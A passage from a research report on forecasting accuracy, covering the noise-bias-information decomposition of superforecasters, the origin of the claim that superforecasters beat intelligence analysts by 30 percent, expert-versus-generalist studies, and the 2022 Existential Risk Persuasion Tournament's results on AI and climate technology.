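Noise is the largest component in every row. The effect of training surprised the researchers most. They had designed the training to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. They suspect it helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. A forecast of 95 percent implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90 percent implies only 9 to 1, and someone who doesn't recognize the difference will choose between them nearly at random.

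Teammates corrected each other's mistakes. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that if someone entered 20 percent but seemed to mean 80, a teammate might ask whether they had flipped the scale. Teammates also shared what they knew, which is probably why teamwork increased forecasters' information and individual training didn't.

According to the paper, superforecasters owe their success more to reducing random error than to reading the news unusually well. This revises an earlier account by some of the same researchers, who described superforecasters as people who spot subtle clues.

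### How the mix changes over time

Sixty days before an outcome, superforecasters' predictions were less noisy and less biased than those of ordinary trained teams, but not much better informed. Their information advantage grew as the outcome approached. The benefits of teamwork followed the same pattern, coming more from lower bias early on and more from better information later, while noise reduction mattered throughout.

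*Forecasting Accuracy*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about the paper, draws a stronger conclusion. It notes that the information benefit of teams fades at about 30 days and suggests that additional information doesn't help accuracy beyond that point. The blogger calls this a personal inference and invites corrections.

Teammates can only share what at least one of them knows. If nobody on the team knows anything useful about an event two months away, teamwork won't raise γ, but a well-placed outsider might. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up on ways of combining forecasts. When the Syrian civil war started in 2011, few forecasters had inside information about how it would end, so they were all about equally ignorant. This explanation covers only what the participants knew, and better information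 may have existed elsewhere.

The one exception to superforecasters' low bias came about ten days before the outcome, when they became more biased than ordinary teams because they pushed their forecasts of change too close to zero. The researchers suspect that they were trying to finish first. If an event has a 5 percent chance, a forecast of 0.5 percent will usually score slightly better than a forecast of 5 percent, and a run of these small gains might put a forecaster in first place. But the expected score is slightly worse, at 0.0495 against 0.0475, because the penalty is heavy when the event does happen.

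### How much information makes up for noise

Superforecasters had almost twice as much information as untrained people, yet this extra information explains only 8.1 percentage points of the improvement. The model's formula for the expected Brier score helps show why. Satopää and colleagues don't use the formula to calculate how much extra information would offset a given amount of noise, so the numbers in the rest of this subsection are this report's own calculations. The calculations assume a base rate of 50 percent and no bias, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

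If p is the forecast and Y the outcome (1 or 0), the expected Brier score is the average of Y, minus twice the average of pY, plus the average of p². The average of Y is 1/2. Each of the other two averages equals the probability that two correlated normal variables are both above zero. When both variables have a mean of zero and their correlation is r, this probability is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. For pY the correlation is γ/√(1 + δ), and for p² it is (γ + δ)/(1 + δ). Putting these together gives

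expected Brier score = 1/4 + [arcsin((γ + δ)/(1 + δ)) − 2 arcsin(γ/√(1 + δ))] / 2π.

The last column of the table below assumes that forecasters know how noisy they are and pull their forecasts back towards 50 percent by the right amount, a case the paper's model rules out. These forecasters score 1/4 − arcsin(γ²/(γ + δ))/2π, the same as a noise-free forecaster with information γ²/(γ + δ).

| | γ | δ | Score if unaware of noise | Score if allowing for noise |
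|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.293 | 0.238 |
| Superforecaster's information only | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.259 | 0.214 |
| Superforecaster's low noise only | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.223 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.193 | 0.183 |

For people who are unaware of their noise, a superforecaster's low noise lowers the score by 0.057, from 0.293 to 0.236, while a superforecaster's information lowers it by 0.034. Reaching 0.236 through information alone would require raising γ from 0.32 to about 0.82. At this level of noise, the score never falls below about 0.231. Past a γ of roughly 0.92, it gets worse again because the forecaster grows more confident in a reading that is still full of errors.

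An untrained person who allowed for their own noise would improve from 0.293 to 0.238 without learning anything new about the world or becoming less erratic. After that adjustment, gaining a superforecaster's information would help them more than gaining a superforecaster's low noise (0.214 against 0.223). Much of the error that the model attributes to noise therefore comes from overconfidence. The paper deliberately classes overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

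Information and low noise also make each other more valuable. Raising γ from 0.32 to 0.60 improves the score by 0.034 at untrained noise and by 0.043 at a superforecaster's noise. Someone with a superforecaster's values could improve their score from 0.193 to 0.148 by removing all remaining noise. A large gain in information, raising γ from 0.60 to 0.80, could improve it almost as much, to 0.160.

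The split also depends on the kind of question, so the 17 percent figure would not carry over to every set of questions. In this simplified case, information accounts for 39 percent of the improvement from the top row to the bottom one for forecasters unaware of their noise. In the tournament, information's share was 26 percent, counting only information and noise and not bias.

### Whether information is really that unimportant

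The main reason not to conclude from this result that information hardly matters is that everyone in the tournament could see much the same news. If every student in a class has the same textbook, differences in their marks will mostly come from other things, such as how carefully they work, but that doesn't make the textbook useless. Information can explain a large share of the gap in a study only if the groups differ a lot in the information they have.

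IARPA's deliberately broad mix of questions kept those differences small. An engineer might have had a much higher γ than any superforecaster on a set of questions about semiconductor manufacturing, but the tournament wasn't meant to test that.

Another problem is that γ measures the information a forecaster uses, not all the information they have access to. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), which supplied the idea behind γ, gives the example of someone who thinks that elections are all about the economy. This person may read all the political news but will use only the economic indicators, so their γ is low despite their wide access to information.

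Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five versions of one language model, each rewarded by a different scoring rule, and gave them all the same news summaries for 965 questions. The versions still differed in estimated information, with the one trained on the Brier score among the highest. Since they all started from the same model and saw the same summaries, the difference must come from what each had learned to do with the summaries. Most versions had only one training run, so some of the differences may be chance, but the contrast between the Brier version and one trained on a logarithmic score held up over three runs.

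This means some of the 17 percent reflects skill. Superforecasters may have had a higher γ because they searched harder or recognised what was relevant. Access itself probably explains even less of their advantage, since they had no special access.

However, poor access may cause some of the noise. In the model, noise comes from irrelevant signals that people mistake for relevant ones. An outsider who has to rely on rumours will pick up many such signals, which an insider can avoid by looking up the actual figure. Satopää and colleagues list filtering out misleading news sources as a way to reduce noise. Better access could therefore improve a forecaster on two of the model's three components, information and noise, and part of the improvement would appear in the model as noise reduction.

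The follow-up on combining forecasts gives another reason to think that superforecasters were limited by access to information rather than by diligence. When people disagree because they know different things, a sophisticated way of combining their forecasts should beat a simple average. For superforecasters it didn't, except shortly before the outcome. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of their disagreement was noise, that they had kept very little information from each other, and that there may not have been much more useful public information to find. If so, only non-public information could have raised their γ much further.

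Selection also affects the result. Superforecasters earned the title through low Brier scores, not random assignment, and according to the paper, a very noisy forecaster can't keep those up over many questions. They also worked in elite teams, so comparing them with untrained individuals mixes talent with the effects of teamwork. Comparing them with trained teams removes some of the teamwork effect, and information's share of their advantage stays about the same, at 19 percent. But we still can't tell from this how well an ordinary person would forecast with a superforecaster's discipline.

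Finally, the noise term may absorb errors in the model. Noise is the variation left over after the model accounts for information, so if the model describes one group of forecasters badly, the misfit can look like noise. There is some sign of misfit, since putting the published estimates back into the formula gives expected Brier scores of about 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.130 for superforecasters, while the real scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model predicts the gap between the groups almost correctly (0.115 against 0.11), but its expected scores for both are about 0.05 worse than the real ones.

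Satopää and colleagues ran several checks that make a serious error less likely. The method recovered the right values from simulated data, even when the data violated some of its assumptions. In a small experiment, people also predicted the moves of bots in a repeated game. Some participants saw about twice as many earlier rounds as others, and some saw rounds with random errors added. The model correctly identified which group had more information and which had more noise, so γ does respond to real differences in access.

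Together, these findings are good evidence that discipline explains most of the difference between ordinary and excellent forecasters who read the same news about geopolitics. They are much weaker evidence about how much secret information or specialist knowledge would improve forecasts.

### What this leaves open for AI

Access to information varies far more on AI questions than it did in the tournament. An AI company employee's γ could be close to 1 on a question about next month's launches. But the employee may know little more than anyone else about the effects of AI in 2040, so forecasters with less noise and bias would again have the advantage on that question.

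Bias may also work differently in AI forecasting. Untrained people in the tournament expected too much change, so staying closer to the status quo would have helped them. On AI progress, almost everyone has recently expected too little change, so the same habit could make forecasts worse. Someone with low bias on geopolitics might not have low bias on AI.

These things would be harder to measure on AI questions. The model treats questions as independent of each other, which was roughly true of a tournament that covered bond yields, sea ice and Ebola. Questions about benchmark scores, revenue and data centres all depend partly on how fast AI is improving. A forecaster who misjudges that pace will miss in the same direction on many questions, which will look like a strong bias even if it was a single unlucky guess. Fifty such questions may provide little more evidence about a forecaster than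 a handful of unrelated ones.

The calculation above gives a rough idea of what a well-informed generalist would need to match the superforecaster's 0.193. A generalist with an untrained volunteer's noise and no awareness of it could never do so, however much inside information they had. If they allowed for the noise correctly, a γ of about 0.80 would be enough. That is a lot of information, but someone with full access to a company's plans might have it on a question that those plans largely settle.

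## Analysts and experts against generalist forecasters outside AI

No published study seems to compare superforecasters with intelligence analysts on the same questions. The well-known claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30 percent usually rests on a study that compared something else. If true, the claim would be some of the best evidence that judgement matters more than access to secret information, since analysts can read intercepted messages while superforecasters mostly read the news. Studies of medicine and social science, where few of the relevant facts are secret, are a better guide to the value of expertise.

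### Where the 30 percent came from

In *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column published on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius argued that the National Security Agency was collecting more information than it could sensibly use. As evidence, he cited a participant in the Good Judgment Project, who reported that secret intercepts didn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate and that the top outside forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read such intercepts. Tetlock added that too much information can overwhelm analysts and make their forecasts worse.

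Ignatius's column gave no data. In a comment on the review by technicalities and Yagudin, a co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting wrote that someone had leaked the result to Ignatius and that much of the relevant information is classified. The intelligence community never denied the claim, but that is weak evidence for it because intelligence agencies often stay silent.

Ignatius can't have relied on the study that people now cite, an unpublished paper dated 2015 by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and three colleagues. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff at Good Judgment Inc., point out that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. They suggest that he may have seen results from the previous year.

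Over time, people came to treat the leak and the study as the same finding. In 2017, Mellers, Tetlock and others wrote that Goldstein had found superforecasters outperforming analysts by roughly 30 percent. Good Judgment's website also cited the study this way. In March 2022, a commenter on technicalities and Yagudin's review objected that the data included thousands of ordinary forecasters. Good Judgment then confirmed that Goldstein's study had no group made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admit that Good Judgment's imprecise wording added to the confusion.

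### What Goldstein compared

The analysts in this comparison made their forecasts on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the US government's classified network. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts on an event, and the price serves as a probability. If a contract pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent. The analysts traded in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020.

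The other side was a formula called All Surveys Logit. It combined the latest forecasts from Good Judgment Project members who entered probabilities directly, a method researchers call a prediction poll. They included thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The formula gave more weight to members with better records, more expertise and stronger results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, because an average is usually too cautious when people hold different pieces of evidence.

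The formula's error was about 0.15, roughly 35 percent lower than the analysts' market's 0.23. If Goldstein used the tournament's two-sided Brier score, as seems likely, an error of 0.15 is roughly equivalent to missing by 27 percentage points every time, and 0.23 to missing by 34.

But the formula was only one way of combining the volunteers' forecasts, and the others did much less well.

| What the Good Judgment Project used | Result against the analysts' market |
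|---|---|
| All Surveys Logit | About 35 percent more accurate |
| A prediction market of volunteers | About as accurate |
| A plain average of volunteers' forecasts | Notably less accurate |

Depending on the method, volunteers without security clearances beat the analysts, tied with them or lost to them. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (IFP, 2023), a follow-up by Gavin Leech and Yagudin, reports that the amateurs led by 10 percent in a fair comparison, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody knows how accurate the analysts' forecasts would have been if they had been aggregated with All Surveys Logit, but Yagudin expects that this would have closed much of the gap.

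### Other problems with the comparison

Goldstein chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, because it had the lowest error of about twenty methods. Choosing a method this way tends to overstate its accuracy, since some of its lead will be luck. Goldstein and colleagues reply that several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it, so the late choice probably explains little of the 35 percent.

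The scoring may matter more. The study averaged each question's score over the days it was open, and a question like "Will this happen by June?" closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose an event has a 20 percent chance of happening on day 10 and no chance later, and the question otherwise stays open for 100 days. Each day's forecast before then makes up a tenth of the final score if the event happens, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score during those ten days is therefore about 71 percent rather than 20. The project rewarded poll members on this measure, so they had a reason to give forecasts higher than their real estimates. Both markets used a different rule that doesn't have this problem. Technicalities and Yagudin mention the flaw in a footnote but don't estimate its effect, which would be much smaller on most real questions than in this example.

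The analysts' market also had weaknesses that had little to do with the analysts' ability. A market needs plenty of active traders, and the white paper's co-author notes that a classified network limits who can take part. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the intelligence community made so little use of the market. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics, which includes analysts' lack of any professional incentive to use it. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market's forecasts, and people may not try very hard on forecasts they expect nobody to read.

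The market also may not have reflected expert opinion. Analysts tend to specialise, but the questions covered a wide range of subjects and traders chose which ones to answer. The white paper's co-author imagines a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa trying to forecast the price of the rouble. Some analysts probably kept to their own subjects, and others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Without knowing who traded on what, we can't use the result to compare superforecasters with experts.

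### What survives of the claim

Superforecasters may well have been more accurate than the analysts' market. All Surveys Logit had beaten that market by about 35 percent in the tournament's third year. In the fourth year, the Good Judgment Project ran a market for superforecasters only, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions.

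This partly answers the complaint that the study compared a poll with a market. It is also consistent with a statement from the project, quoted by AI Impacts, that put the project's lead over the analysts' market at "25 or 30 percent", about the same as superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. However, the fourth-year argument combines results from different years and questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

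Even if superforecasters were ahead, their lead would mainly show the benefit of selection. The project picked its top 2 percent from thousands of volunteers, but nobody picked the top 2 percent of analysts, who might have beaten the superforecasters.

The comparison between the two markets is more useful than the famous comparison for judging the value of secret information, because both groups traded on the same questions and neither consisted only of proven forecasters. The analysts had classified files, but they were only about as accurate as the volunteers, who relied on the internet. If secret information gave a large advantage, the analysts should have been more accurate, unless something else held them back, such as thin trading or lack of effort.

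The choice of questions may have hidden some of that advantage. IARPA could only ask questions that it was willing to show to thousands of volunteers and could check against public reports. This ruled out many questions that a secret source would settle, such as whether a covert program exists.

### Analysts' reports against their own market

Analysts normally express their views in written reports, not by trading points. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) tested the accuracy of 99 forecasts from 41 such reports on more than 30 regions. Each report reflected the shared view of analysts from several agencies who were among the most expert on its topic. Both the report writers and the traders in the internal market had security clearances, so the study compares topic experts with a broader crowd and can't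 show how much access to secret information improves forecasts.

Stastny and Lehner compared analysts' reports with a market that traded on the same events. In a fictional example from the paper, the event is fighting between two groups that kills at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. Because the reports used phrases like "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, five other experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. Stastny and Lehner then compared these estimates with the market price on the same day. On average, the estimates from the reports differed from the outcome by 0.416 and the market prices by 0.302.

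The traders had more recent news, because the questions reached the market 13 to 237 days after each report came out. But the market's lead was smaller after longer delays, falling from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.017 for delays of more than 50. It should have been larger if more recent news explained it. When readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the average miss fell only to 0.394.

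The reports made events sound too likely. Readers took them to give 24 events about a 70 percent chance, and 8 of those happened. Readers took them to give another 29 events about a 30 percent chance, and one happened. The market overestimated the chances of events less often.

Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, objected that the study had measured the five readers and not the reports. The readers gave their own forecasts first and then had to set them aside, which is hard to do. Their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with their readings of the reports. Across the five readers, accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.98, so how accurate a report appeared depended largely on who had read it.

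Mandel also calculated Brier scores from the study's data. The last row of the table is a further calculation from the published counts, which show that 18 of the 99 events happened.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.252 |
| Reports, adjusted by readers for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Internal market | 0.188 |
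| Readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |
| Answering 18 percent every time | about 0.149 |

The readers worked alone, yet they did about as well as the market before reading the reports and slightly better afterwards, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. This casts doubt on Stastny and Lehner's suggestion that the market won through the wisdom of crowds. Mandel lists other possible reasons for the market's lead over the reports, such as traders' freedom to choose their questions and decide when to update their forecasts.

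In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny compare the readers' task to predicting Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copying a forecast from a weather website. The two sets of numbers would be highly correlated even if the copying was perfect, because summers are warmer than winters. To allow for this, they correlated each reader's own forecasts with a different reader's interpretations of the reports. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these figures is about 0.12, so they conclude that readers' opinions explain roughly 12 percent of the variation in their interpretations of the reports.

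They also argue that a report has no hidden "true" probability, so a report that mentions a "fair chance" should be judged by what readers take that to mean. Even a large bias among readers would then help explain why the reports did badly, and would not invalidate the result.

The reply deals well with the 0.52 correlation, but it doesn't explain why individual readers matched the market. It also changes what the study can show, because a specialist may have known the right answer and expressed it badly. In 22 of the 83 cases with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. That disagreement should worry policymakers, and it also makes the reports a poor measure of what the specialists knew.

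As the last row of the table shows, a person who simply assumed that most alarming possibilities don't come true would have matched the best group and beaten the market, although no one knew in advance that 18 percent of the events would happen. Stastny and Lehner note that both the reports and the market were poorly calibrated by the standards of earlier research, meaning that their stated probabilities didn't closely match the frequency of events. Canadian intelligence analysts who put numbers in their reports did far better, so the study's results shouldn't be taken as typical of analysts.

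The five readers somewhat resemble the well-informed generalist. They had broad experience and access to the classified reports, but knew less about each topic than the specialists who wrote them. After reading the reports, they made forecasts that were much more accurate than the ones they found there. Readers moved away from a report's forecast in 37 cases, and doing so improved accuracy in 32 of them. The specialists' analysis seems to have contained useful information that their conclusions didn't reflect. But the readers were all intelligence professionals, no superforecaster took part, and a fixed answer would have done just as well.

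### The secrecy heuristic

Analysts may also have trouble using secret information because they trust it too much. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, describe a "secrecy heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people infer that information is good because it is secret.

Researchers ran three experiments about US foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending how to treat foreign political candidates. In the second, people rated documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council as relatively higher in quality when they were secret. The third experiment found the same effect for a National Security Council document, and people also thought better of others' decisions when those relied on secret information. Writing in The New York Times during the debate over the National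 Security Agency's surveillance, the researchers warned that people inflate the value of information "simply because it is secret".

Some trust in secrecy is reasonable because governments have more reason to classify a good source than a useless one. A secret label might therefore be weak evidence of quality, but people go wrong when they give it more weight than it deserves.

The Brier score shows how much overreacting to new information can hurt a forecast. Suppose public evidence supports a 30 percent chance of a coup, and a secret report, weighed properly, would raise it to 40 percent. An analyst who never sees the report and says 30 percent has an expected score 0.01 worse than a forecast of 40 percent would get, while one who reads it and jumps to 60 percent does 0.04 worse. In general, new information makes a forecast worse when the forecaster moves more than twice as far as it justifies.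 Smaller overreactions lose part of the benefit but still improve the forecast.

This could explain why the analysts' market did no better than the volunteers' market, and Goldstein's paper lists it as one possible reason. It remains a guess because the participants in *The Secrecy Heuristic* rated documents and made recommendations, and nobody scored them on forecasts. Professional analysts also see secret material every day and may have learned how often it is wrong.

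### Generalists and experts where nothing is secret

Technicalities and Yagudin searched for every study that compared forecasters with experts. They are 99 percent confident that good forecasters beat the general public, which they consider almost trivial because forecasters follow the news more closely. They are 95 percent confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies on whether forecasters beat experts, and many of those were poor. Some had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast, and in others the experts had goals besides accuracy.

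They also doubt that top forecasters are very rare, though with only 33 percent confidence. On this view, an expert who learns the basics of forecasting and practises regularly could match the best. One reason is the CSET Foretell tournament, in which Yagudin's own team had a relative Brier score four times better than the official "top forecaster" team's.

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) shows that narrow specialisation added little to general political expertise. The book is famous for finding that experts on a region did no better than "dilettantes", and many people believe this settled whether experts forecast better than generalists. But Leech points out that the dilettantes in the main experiment also had PhDs and were experts in a neighbouring area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix. Undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so the book doesn't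 show that expertise is useless.

### Forecasting disease

The best evidence comparing crowds of experts and forecasters on equal terms comes from infectious disease. The forecasting company Hypermind ran a project in which public health experts and experienced forecasters answered 217 questions. The forecasters were about 3 percent more accurate, according to IFP. If the experts had scored 0.200, for example, the forecasters would have scored 0.194, where lower is better. This gap is too small to matter for most decisions, and the figure comes from a talk about unpublished work. In an earlier part of the project, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

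People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best, as one would expect if knowledge and skill each help. This suggests that the 3 percent difference is small because the two advantages are similar in size. However, the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better at it than most of their colleagues. Leech and Yagudin note that forecasters might have a larger lead over typical experts.

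Forecasters compared better with experts on COVID-19. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of experts at predicting how many cases and deaths the United States would have by certain dates. An anonymous Metaculus user also gave one of the earliest warnings about the disease, when many experts were playing down the danger. That warning is weaker evidence than the forecasts of cases and deaths, because on a site with many users, someone will be right early.

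Leech and Yagudin conclude that the best forecasters probably have an advantage of 10 percent or more over experts without training in probability. That estimate seems high given a 3 percent lead in forecasting disease and a statistically insignificant 10 percent lead over intelligence analysts. They also warn that studies often fail to check whether the two groups were the same size or updated their forecasts equally often. A large site whose users revise their forecasts every day has an advantage over a small panel that answers occasionally, regardless of which group knows more about viruses.

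Forecasters in these studies could also use the experts' work. During the pandemic, epidemiologists published models, case data and estimates of how the virus spread, and anyone could read them. A good forecaster could compare several models, notice where they disagreed and settle on a probability. A tie between forecasters and epidemiologists therefore doesn't show how forecasters would do if the experts kept their findings to themselves, as AI companies do with unpublished results.

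People also sometimes need experts to explain a situation rather than forecast it. Leech and Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story on Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser during the first months of the pandemic. According to Story, Cummings said that some of the most useful material in government was a general explanation of what was going on, because it helped people think about their options.

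### Predicting the results of experiments

Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope studied a more controlled case in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and the researchers tried different ways to motivate them, such as varying payments, donations to charity or comparisons with other people. They then asked 208 academic experts to predict how many points workers would score under each of 15 conditions. They also asked undergraduates, business students and online workers to predict the same scores. Everyone saw the same description of the experiment and the results of a few benchmark conditions, so differences in access to information were small.

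The experts were more accurate than the non-experts on average, but their lead disappeared when forecasts were scored only on whether they ranked the conditions correctly. This suggests that their knowledge helped them more in judging the size of effects than in judging which incentives would work best. Among the experts, seniority, citations and field of research did not predict accuracy.

DellaVigna and Pope then looked for good forecasters among the non-experts, using signs such as effort and accuracy on another part of the task. The group they selected beat the experts. An academic department might get more accurate predictions by testing many amateurs than by asking its professors.

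This comparison has the same weakness as the one between superforecasters and analysts, because it sets selected amateurs against unselected experts. Amateurs do have the practical advantage of much greater numbers, so the best of them may be very good even if the average is poor. Leech and Yagudin add that when nobody has scored the experts, a policymaker can often identify an excellent forecaster but has to settle for an average expert. Hiring the forecaster can then make sense even if the best expert would be better.

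The main thing missing from the evidence outside AI is a test of the best forecasters against the best experts on the same questions, and no comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide one.

### When special knowledge has paid off

Secret information helped most clearly in predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence was calling the risk notable by early December 2021 and later called it very high. Metaculus users didn't put the chance of an invasion above 50 percent until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, forecasters gave only a 15 percent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

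A single event can't show that analysts are better in general, and we can't calculate a Brier score for the word "notable". But the reason the analysts succeeded is fairly clear. The outcome depended mostly on a decision by a small group of people, and the United States could watch their preparations. Superforecasters usually start from a low base rate for wars, which would have misled them in this case.

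Forecasters also knew about the American warnings, because the government had made them public. But they lacked the evidence behind the warnings, so they had to decide how far to trust the government. This made the warnings much less useful to them than the evidence would have been.

Secret information should help less when the outcome depends on many people who haven't made up their minds. An intercepted call may reveal what a minister wants, but not whether parliament will agree, how the markets will react or what protesters will do next month. Many of the tournament's questions were of this kind, and the analysts' market did no better on them than the volunteers' market.

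The value of specialist knowledge depends largely on whether an outsider can catch up by reading. A person can learn enough about an election or an epidemic in a few evenings to make a sensible forecast, and experts and experienced forecasters have performed almost equally well on such subjects. Leech and Yagudin accept that this does not hold in research mathematics, where people without deep training may not even understand the question. They expect untrained intuition to fail quickly in physics too.

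The studies give more support to training experts than to replacing them. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best in the disease project, and Leech and Yagudin think that experts with forecasting training probably beat both untrained experts and generalists. An hour of instruction measurably improved ordinary volunteers' forecasts in the tournament, so a specialist may learn to use probabilities in an afternoon, much less time than a generalist would need to learn virology.

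## Superforecasters and specialists on AI and other technologies

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI. The specialists came closer on four prominent results, although both groups expected too little progress. The specialists did worse on climate technology, and the two groups have roughly tied over all the questions scored so far. The AI results are therefore weaker evidence for trusting specialists on AI than they seem on their own.

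### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions concerned the next few years and others the chance of human extinction by 2100.

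*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate groups. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and members debated the questions before forecasting again. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, but four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

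This comparison is fairer than most between analysts and volunteers. Both groups answered the same questions over the same months, and each could read the other's arguments. Neither group had special access to AI companies' unpublished results, so the tournament mainly compares professional knowledge with forecasting skill.

*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that 14 to 19 experts answered several questions about the cost and growth of AI computing, and only 5 to 7 of them specialised in AI. The others studied different risks or existential risk in general. The choice of which experts to count matters because AI specialists generally expected AI to reach milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

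### Four results on AI

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the forecasters did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Test | What it involves | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
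|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance in the leading contest for school pupils | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance.

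The experts' average probability over the four questions was 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters' was 9.7 percent. If these figures are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50 percent over many questions, because progress would sometimes beat the forecast and sometimes fall short. Both groups were well below that, so on this reading both underestimated progress, though the experts did so by less.

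### How far this should move a reader

The table compares how well the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities predicted AI progress. Each entry is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the result was if the experts' probability was right than if the superforecasters' was. It shows how far the result should shift someone's odds. The calculation that follows is this report's own.

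If the four questions are independent, we can multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 (using unrounded ratios).

A reader who started undecided between the two groups would then be 98 percent confident in the experts' numbers. Even someone who had favoured the superforecasters by 4 to 1 would favour the experts by 16 to 1.

But the questions aren't independent. The same language models take MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a better model tends to raise all three scores. The Olympiad result also came from improvements in how models reason. If a single cause drove all four results, they amount to one observation, and a typical ratio is fairer than the product. The fourth root of the product, 65, is about 2.8, or roughly 3 to 1.

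| How much independent evidence the four results provide | Ratio in favour of experts | Confidence in experts, starting undecided | Confidence in experts, starting 4 to 1 against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions' worth | 65 | 98% | 94% |
| Two questions' worth | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| One question's worth | 2.8 | 74% | 42% |

The truth is probably much closer to the bottom row than the top. A reader who began with moderate trust in superforecasters could still reasonably prefer them after seeing all four results, though less strongly than before.

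The calculation also treats the groups' probabilities as exact. When only a handful of specialists answer a question, replacing one or two of them could noticeably change the expert figure. The ratio compares two sets of numbers about AI tests, so it doesn't show whether the experts would also be better at forecasting regulation or unemployment.

### Too hopeful about climate technology

On two climate technologies, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off.

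| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 10,000 tonnes | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes |

For hydrogen, the superforecasters' forecast was $3 too low and the experts' was $4 too low. For carbon capture, the superforecasters expected 32 times the actual amount and the experts 60 times.

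This suggests that the experts may have predicted progress in AI better because they were more optimistic, not because they knew more about AI. People who devote their careers to a technology may expect it to do well, and AI happened to be the technology that did.

If experts have better knowledge, they should be closer to the truth than superforecasters in their own field, whether progress is fast or slow. If they are merely hopeful, they should always expect more progress than superforecasters and be right only when progress is fast. The six results fit the second explanation. The experts expected more progress in all six, and they were closer on the four where progress was fast and further away on the two where it was slow.

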